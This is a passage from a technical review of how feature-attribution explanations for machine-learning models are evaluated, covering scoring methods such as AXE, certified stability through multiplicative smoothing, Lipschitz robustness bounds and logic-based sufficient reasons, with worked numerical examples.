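Failing the randomization test can be misleading too. Gradient × Input always leaves black pixels blank if the image format codes black as 0. On a mostly black image, its heatmaps before and after randomization therefore match over most of the image, even though the explainer responds fully to the weights everywhere else. Its score depends on how the researcher measures similarity between heatmaps. Haufe and colleagues add that the test, like deletion and retraining, takes little account of how the features depend on one another.

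### Telling equally accurate models apart

Rawal and colleagues judge explanations by a practical task: choosing among models that make almost the same predictions in different ways (a *Rashomon set*). A bank may have several such models, one of which may rely on a protected attribute such as sex. Explanations could help the bank choose, provided that they differ when the models do and that they score higher for doing so.

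One common way to score an explanation is to take a linear model's coefficients as the right answer and check only whether the explanation puts the features in the same order with the same signs. Suppose one model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.3. Any explanation that gives both features positive weights and ranks the first one higher gets full marks for both models, so the score doesn't reward an explainer for reporting the difference between them. A measure that also uses the coefficients' relative sizes, such as cosine distance, would distinguish the two models.

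Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a score that doesn't alter any inputs. It keeps only the explanation's highest-ranked features, finds the real cases most similar to the explained one on those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for the explained case. If they do, those features are informative about the model's output.

AXE reportedly detected manipulated explanations every time. The manipulation was a kind of attack that Slack and others devised, which works only on explainers and scores that use artificial inputs. AXE uses none, so the attack can't affect it. The result is good evidence that AXE withstands this attack, but it doesn't establish how well AXE judges explanations of models that nobody has tampered with.

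AXE also can't always identify which feature a model uses. If two columns are identical and the model uses only the first, the second predicts the output equally well, so an explanation that credits the wrong column gets the same score. The bank could learn that sex predicts the output, but not whether the model uses the sex column or a close substitute. Observational SHAP has the same limitation because both methods depend only on the model's outputs for cases that occur in the data.

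### When scores disagree

The scores measure different things, so they can rank the same methods differently. On Carmichael and Scheirer's artificial models, LIME and MAPLE, another explainer that fits local linear functions, swapped places when only the error measure changed, from cosine distance to Euclidean distance. Unlike cosine distance, Euclidean distance also counts errors in the overall size of the contributions. Haufe and colleagues warn that developers can exploit such disagreements by choosing the score on which their own explainer looks best.

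Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found a similar conflict between scores when they compared ways of training a network to rely on the right part of an image. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the type of clothing but isn't part of the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner in one version, the kind of background in another, and a tint over the whole image in a third. They tested the networks on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the type of clothing.

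Some training methods penalised the network when its heatmap highlighted anything outside the clothes. These methods increased the share of highlighting that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised test accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Another method showed the network images with everything except the clothes masked out, and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A researcher who looked only at the heatmaps would have picked the approach that improved accuracy less. Neither better-looking heatmaps nor higher accuracy reliably coincided with better scores on deletion-style fidelity tests.

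The experiment compares training methods rather than explainers, and its shortcuts are artificial. But it shows that a network can learn to produce heatmaps people would approve of while still relying on much the same cues.

### What researchers define and what users check

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) trace much of this confusion to missing definitions. They reviewed 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. User studies were equally rare.

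The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer yes-or-no questions about the papers. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 per cent). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 97 per cent. Errors matter most for rare answers. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 11 per cent of papers without a formal definition, the reported figure would be about 11 per cent even if no paper had one. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that formal definitions are uncommon is much safer, unless the model missed most of them.

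Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainers. Fifteen said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. When choosing a method, 18 had considered how easy it was to implement and 16 how popular it was, while 10 cited rigorous research behind it.

The 34 respondents were not a random sample, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Even if the sample had been random, the share of all users who didn't know how to check quality could plausibly be anywhere between about 30 and 60 per cent. About three quarters of the respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Since many of the same people couldn't check whether the explanations were right, their satisfaction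 is weak evidence of quality.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability lacks the clear measure of progress that deep learning had, where anyone could see whether predictions were improving. This is their answer to the objection that practice often runs ahead of theory, as it did in deep learning, and that definitions will follow once good explainers exist. They suggest choosing a specific task, such as finding errors in a model, and testing whether a score predicts how well people do it with the explanations. Researchers could then use the score as a cheaper substitute for some user studies of that task, but they would have to test it again before using it for another task.

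## Guarantees that have been proved, and what they cost

Researchers use scores in place of theorems to evaluate explanations, but some theorems do exist. They cover a narrower property than fidelity, a smaller class of models, or both.

Several of these guarantees start by converting every attribution to a common format, for example by keeping only the highest-ranked quarter of the features and discarding the scores. LIME, SHAP and a gradient then all give a set of features, which anyone can test by blanking out the other features and running the model on what is left. However, the reader loses the weights and signs.

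### Certifying that extra features change nothing

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of a photograph that a vision transformer classifies as a goldfish. The model still returns "goldfish" when given only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest, but it returns "axolotl" when one more patch is added. The selected patches are a poor explanation of "goldfish" if slightly more of the same photograph changes the answer.

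Xue and colleagues call an explanation *stable* if adding any other features of the input leaves the class unchanged. If an image has 64 patches and the explanation selects 16, there are $2^{48}$ possible additions, or about 280 trillion. They therefore certify a weaker property, that adding any $r$ or fewer other features leaves the class unchanged. The number $r$ is the *radius* of the certificate.

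The proof needs a model whose output changes little when one feature appears. *Multiplicative smoothing* builds such a model from any classifier. It makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a share $\lambda$ of the copies and sets it to zero in the others. It then averages the classifier's probabilities over the copies. Adding a feature affects only the copies that keep it, so no averaged probability can move by more than $\lambda$. If $r$ features are added, the leading class loses at most $r\lambda$ and the runner-up gains at most $r\lambda$. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for their probabilities, the certified radius is

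$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1/8$ and probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, the radius is 2.6, so adding any two patches is safe.

Because the gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, the radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. A larger certificate requires a smaller $\lambda$, which leaves the classifier less to look at. For an image with 64 patches, the numbers are:

| $\lambda$ | Largest possible radius | Patches left per copy of the full image | Patches left per copy when the explanation selects 16 |
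|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1/16 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

With $\lambda=1/8$, the classifier has to recognise the goldfish from about two patches at a time, so the gap between the leading classes is often small. DebugML's *multiplicative smoothing*, a post on the research group's blog, reports a result for 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For about 20 per cent of them, SHAP's selection gave the same class as the whole photograph and had a certified radius of at least 1 per cent of the image. One patch is 1.6 per cent of the image, so at most about a fifth of the photographs had a certificate that covered adding even one patch.

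The true radius is probably larger than the guaranteed one, because the bound assumes that a new patch has the worst possible effect in every copy that keeps it. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the class, the explanations often withstood additions of up to half the image, though the search may have missed some that would have changed it.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy. Xue and colleagues trained the classifiers on masked inputs to prepare them for smoothing, and described the loss in accuracy as small. But the loss was pronounced for the convolutional network ResNet-50, and milder for the vision transformer and for RoBERTa, a language model. Two years later, Xue and Wong co-wrote a follow-up paper that described the trade-offs of this approach as severe.

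The certificate is exact because Xue and colleagues compute the average without sampling. Masking 64 patches independently would require $2^{64}$ copies of the image. Instead, they give each patch a position on a circle and keep the patches inside a window that covers a share $\lambda$ of the circle. Turning the window through 64 positions produces 64 copies, and each patch appears in exactly a share $\lambda$ of them. The proof still holds because it does not require the patches to be masked independently. Each prediction takes 64 runs of the classifier instead of one.

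The guarantee applies to the smoothed model but not to the original classifier, so a hospital that wants the guarantee has to make its predictions with the smoothed model too.

### A percentage instead of a certainty

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, removed the need for smoothing by weakening the guarantee. Their *stability rate* is the share of all additions of up to $r$ features that leave the predicted class unchanged. In an example from DebugML's *soft stability*, LIME and SHAP select similar parts of the same photograph, but at $r = 2$ the stability rate is 0.37 for LIME's selection and 0.76 for SHAP's.

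Anyone who can run the model can estimate this rate. Draw $N$ additions at random and count how many leave the class unchanged. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

150 runs are enough for an error of 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence, regardless of the model or the size of the image. This doesn't require knowing the right explanation, because the property concerns only the model's outputs.

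Even when the rate is high, some additions can change the class. If all 150 draws leave it unchanged, we can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that at most 1.5 per cent of the additions would change it. Jin and colleagues divide images into 196 patches and select 49, so there are 10,879 ways to add up to two of the others, and 1.5 per cent of those is about 160. They present this test as a way to certify the original, exact kind of stability, but its result is a statistical statement about random additions. They acknowledge that such certificates may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings, where someone might deliberately look for additions that change the class.

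The rate at a radius of 100 describes what happens when roughly half of the 147 missing patches return, and hardly reflects small additions. There are far more ways to choose 70 patches out of 147 than to choose 5, so a random addition of "up to 100" patches contains between 60 and 87 of them about 98 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues mention the alternative of measuring the rate separately for each number of added features and reporting the lowest.

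In the experiments on images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based explainers, and every explainer did better than random selection. The explainers were harder to tell apart on RoBERTa.

Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often raised the rate with little loss of accuracy. One reason is that smoothing weakens interactions between features more than it weakens the effects of single features. If the model's output is a sum of terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on, a term for $k$ features survives only in copies that keep all $k$, so smoothing multiplies it by $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda=0.5$, single-feature terms keep half their size, pairs a quarter and triples an eighth. The smoothed model is therefore closer to an additive model, for which SHAP recovers each term.

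They also proved that smoothing improves their method's lower bound on the stability rate from $1-Q/\gamma$ to $1-\lambda Q/\gamma$, where $Q$ depends on the sizes of the terms and $\gamma$ is the distance from the current output to the decision boundary. With $\lambda=0.5$, a bound of 0.6 would rise to 0.8. But the theorem holds $\gamma$ fixed, and smoothing can shrink that distance too. For example, if the gap between two class scores is a sum of contributions from the features present, smoothing with $\lambda=0.5$ halves every contribution and therefore the gap. No prediction changes, so the true stability rate stays the same. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is.

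A stable selection can also be irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose a spam filter returns "spam" only for messages with at least four suspicious words, and an explainer selects "the", "and" and "of" from a friendly letter that has none. The filter returns "not spam" for the whole letter, for the three words alone, and for the three words plus anything else in the letter. The selection is therefore stable, although those words don't affect the filter's output. Stability is more informative for a class such as "goldfish", which the model would not return for a blank image. Even then, it doesn't guarantee a short explanation, since selecting the whole image is always stable.

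### Similar inputs, similar explanations

One can also require explanations to be stable, so that two applicants with nearly identical records receive nearly identical explanations. *Lipschitz* results derive this stability from a limit on how sharply the model's output can change between nearby inputs. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) relaxes the limit so that it must hold for most pairs of nearby inputs, but not all. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) study explainers that remove features, and prove upper bounds on how much their attributions can change when the input or the model changes.

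For interventional SHAP, a simple bound of this kind takes only a few steps. Suppose the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are a distance $r$ apart. The value function fixes the known features and averages over the same population for both inputs, so $v(S)$ differs by at most $Lr$ for any set $S$. Each SHAP value is an average of differences between two such numbers, and therefore

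$$|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')|\le 2Lr .$$

If a loan score can change by at most 0.1 per £1,000 of income, and two applicants differ only by £100 in income, the SHAP value of any feature can differ between them by at most 0.02.

Observational SHAP needs a further assumption because a change in the input also changes which cases the explainer averages over. The assumption must limit how quickly the distribution of those cases changes, or nearly identical inputs can receive different explanations. Suppose the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ and $x_2$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. When $x_2$ is positive, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and when $x_2$ is negative, $x_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 0. The model returns 0 for both (0, 0.01) and (0, −0.01), but the expected output given $x_2$ alone is 0.5 for the first input and −0.5 for the second. The observational SHAP value of $x_2$ is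 therefore 0.25 for the first and −0.25 for the second.

When the model changes instead of the input, observational SHAP values have the advantage over interventional ones. If a bank's old and new models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input the explainer gives them, no interventional SHAP value can change by more than $2\varepsilon$. The bank can't check this condition on real applicants alone, because the explainer also runs the models on artificial ones. The copied-feature models $x_1$ and $x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$ from the discussion of SHAP agree on all real inputs and have the same observational values, but their interventional values are far apart.

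Lin and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic and real data support their bounds, and that making a model smoother can make its attributions more robust. But using the bounds requires finding the limit $L$, which Jin and colleagues describe as often intractable to compute and difficult to approximate. A smooth model also doesn't ensure stable explanations from every explainer. With LIME's default settings for tabular data, the explanation can change abruptly at a bin boundary even when the model is linear.

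These theorems avoid the dispute over what an explanation should aim for because they compare an explainer's output only with its own output for another input or model. This is also their main weakness, since an explainer that gave every applicant the same list of numbers would be perfectly robust. A smoothness limit is more useful when it constrains what the explanation implies about other inputs, as the limits on steepness and curvature do for gradients.

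### Features that force the output

Logic-based explainers prove something about the model's behaviour on all inputs of a certain kind. They look for a set of features whose values force the output, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is a *sufficient reason*, or *abductive explanation*, if no feature in it can be left out. Formally, a set $X$ is sufficient for the output at $x$ if

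$$\text{for every input } x',\quad x'_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in X \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x')=f(x).$$

Huang and Marques-Silva used sets of features called sufficient reasons to define which features are relevant. A sufficient reason must hold for every possible input, while a perfect anchor need only hold for the inputs in a sample.

The model $f=x_1\text{ AND }(x_2\text{ OR }x_3)$ has three features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 at the input (1, 1, 0). Fixing $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$ guarantees this output whatever the value of $x_3$. Neither value is enough alone, because the output is 0 at (1, 0, 0), where $x_1=1$, and at (0, 1, 0), where $x_2=1$.

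*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026) both describe the standard method, developed by Ignatiev and others, for finding such a set for a neural network. The method starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, putting a feature back if the remaining ones no longer force the output. In the example, only $x_3$ can be removed, which leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$.

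The result has no superfluous features, but it need not be the shortest sufficient set. For $x_1\text{ OR }(x_2\text{ AND }x_3)$ at (1, 1, 1), the value $x_1=1$ is sufficient alone. If the procedure checks $x_1$ first, it removes it, because $x_2=1$ and $x_3=1$ together also force the output. It must then keep both, so it returns two features instead of one. Finding the shortest set means comparing many possible sets, which takes more computation.

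A sufficient reason has a fixed format and a fixed objective, so it is clear what would make it wrong, and a proof can rule that out. The method works for any model that a solver can analyse, but it takes computing time and often produces long explanations.

### The cost of each proof

For each feature, the procedure uses a solver to check whether any input agrees with the original on the remaining features but gets a different output. Explaining the output for a 28-by-28-pixel image requires up to 784 checks, which would take about 13 hours at one minute each.

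A single question can also be hard to answer. A ReLU network is linear once we know which units pass on their input and which return zero, so Ignatiev and others described the network with linear constraints and a binary variable for each unit's state. With 20 undecided units there are about a million combinations of states, and with 40 about a trillion. A solver can often discard most of them, but this is not guaranteed.

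One remedy is to calculate the range of values that each unit can receive. If a unit's input is always positive, the solver has to consider only one state for that unit. Fixing the states of 15 out of 20 units leaves 32 combinations for the other five. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* builds on such ranges, while *Slice and Explain* divides the input domain into smaller slices, which generally allows tighter ranges. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses abstraction and refinement, which starts with a simplified network and adds detail back only where the simplified one isn't enough to answer the question.

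*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes slow explanations to methods that repeatedly call a verification program without using the network's structure. Its method uses an *overapproximation*, a set that contains every output the network could produce and possibly some it couldn't. According to the paper, this lets it explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods couldn't handle.

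An overapproximation is safe, because the features left in the explanation still force the output, but it can make explanations longer than necessary. Suppose one unit computes $x+0.5$, another computes $x$, and the score is the first minus the second, so it is always 0.5. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and a program calculates the two ranges separately, it can conclude only that the score lies between −0.5 and 1.5. It then can't prove that the score stays positive when $x$ varies, so $x$ remains in the explanation although it has no effect. The same happens if a solver runs out of time and the program keeps the feature to be safe.

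### When a sufficient reason is too long

A short explanation may not exist, even if the solver is exact. Suppose a model calls a picture of 100 pixels "bright" if their values, each between 0 and 1, add up to more than 50. The picture to explain has a value of 0.8 at every pixel. To guarantee the label "bright" even when all the other pixels are 0, the explanation has to fix at least 63 pixels, which add up to 50.4.

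There are about $3.4\times10^{27}$ ways to choose 63 pixels out of 100, and every choice is an equally good sufficient reason. The order in which the procedure tries the pixels determines which set the user sees. The other 37 pixels may seem unimportant, although the model treats all 100 alike. The sentence "the pixels add up to more than 50" explains the model better, but a set of fixed pixels can't express it.

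The length depends heavily on what the other pixels may do:

| Condition on the pixels outside the explanation | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|
| They may take any value from 0 to 1 | 63 |
| Each may move by at most 0.4 | 26 |
| Each may move by at most 0.1 | 0 |
| They are random, and the output must stay the same 95 per cent of the time | 15 |

Limiting how far the other features may move gives a *distance-restricted* explanation. It is much shorter, but somebody has to choose the distance, just as a LIME user chooses the neighbourhood's width. If the limit is 0.1, the explanation is empty because no permitted change can affect the output. This empty explanation is correct, and useful to someone worried about small disturbances, but it doesn't explain why the picture counts as bright.

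Continuous features cause a further problem. If a model approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt, a sufficient reason for an applicant with £40,000 of income and £30,000 of debt fixes both exact amounts, so it applies to almost nobody else. Ranges, such as an income above £35,000 and a debt below £35,000, cover more people but still exclude an applicant with £34,000 of income and £20,000 of debt, whom the model also approves. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* criticises earlier explanations made of ranges because limits on one feature at a time can't reflect a relationship between features.

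The last row of the table is for a *probabilistic* sufficient reason, which relaxes the requirement of certainty instead. It has to preserve the output for only a chosen share of possible inputs, which cuts the explanation from 63 pixels to 15. In the three-feature example, if all inputs are equally likely, $x_1=1$ alone gives an output of 1 in three cases out of four, so a user who accepts 75 per cent can have an explanation with one feature instead of two.

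Removing features one at a time becomes less reliable under this relaxation. A set of features that forces the output still does so when another feature is added, but adding a feature can lower the probability that the output is preserved. At (1, 1, 0), fixing $x_1=1$ preserves the output 75 per cent of the time, but also fixing $x_3=0$ reduces this to 50 per cent. If the threshold is 75 per cent and the procedure tries to remove $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in that order, it keeps the first two and never finds that $x_1$ is enough. The solver must also count or sample inputs to check a claim about 95 per cent of them, whereas a single counterexample refutes an exact claim.

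According to Xue and colleagues, an algorithm by Blanc, Lange and Tan for binary classifiers has proved guarantees on both the shortness and the probabilistic precision of its explanations. Any such precision, like an anchor's, depends on the distribution of the inputs. The 15 pixels in the example are enough if the other pixels are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, but they may preserve the output far less often if the others are usually dark.
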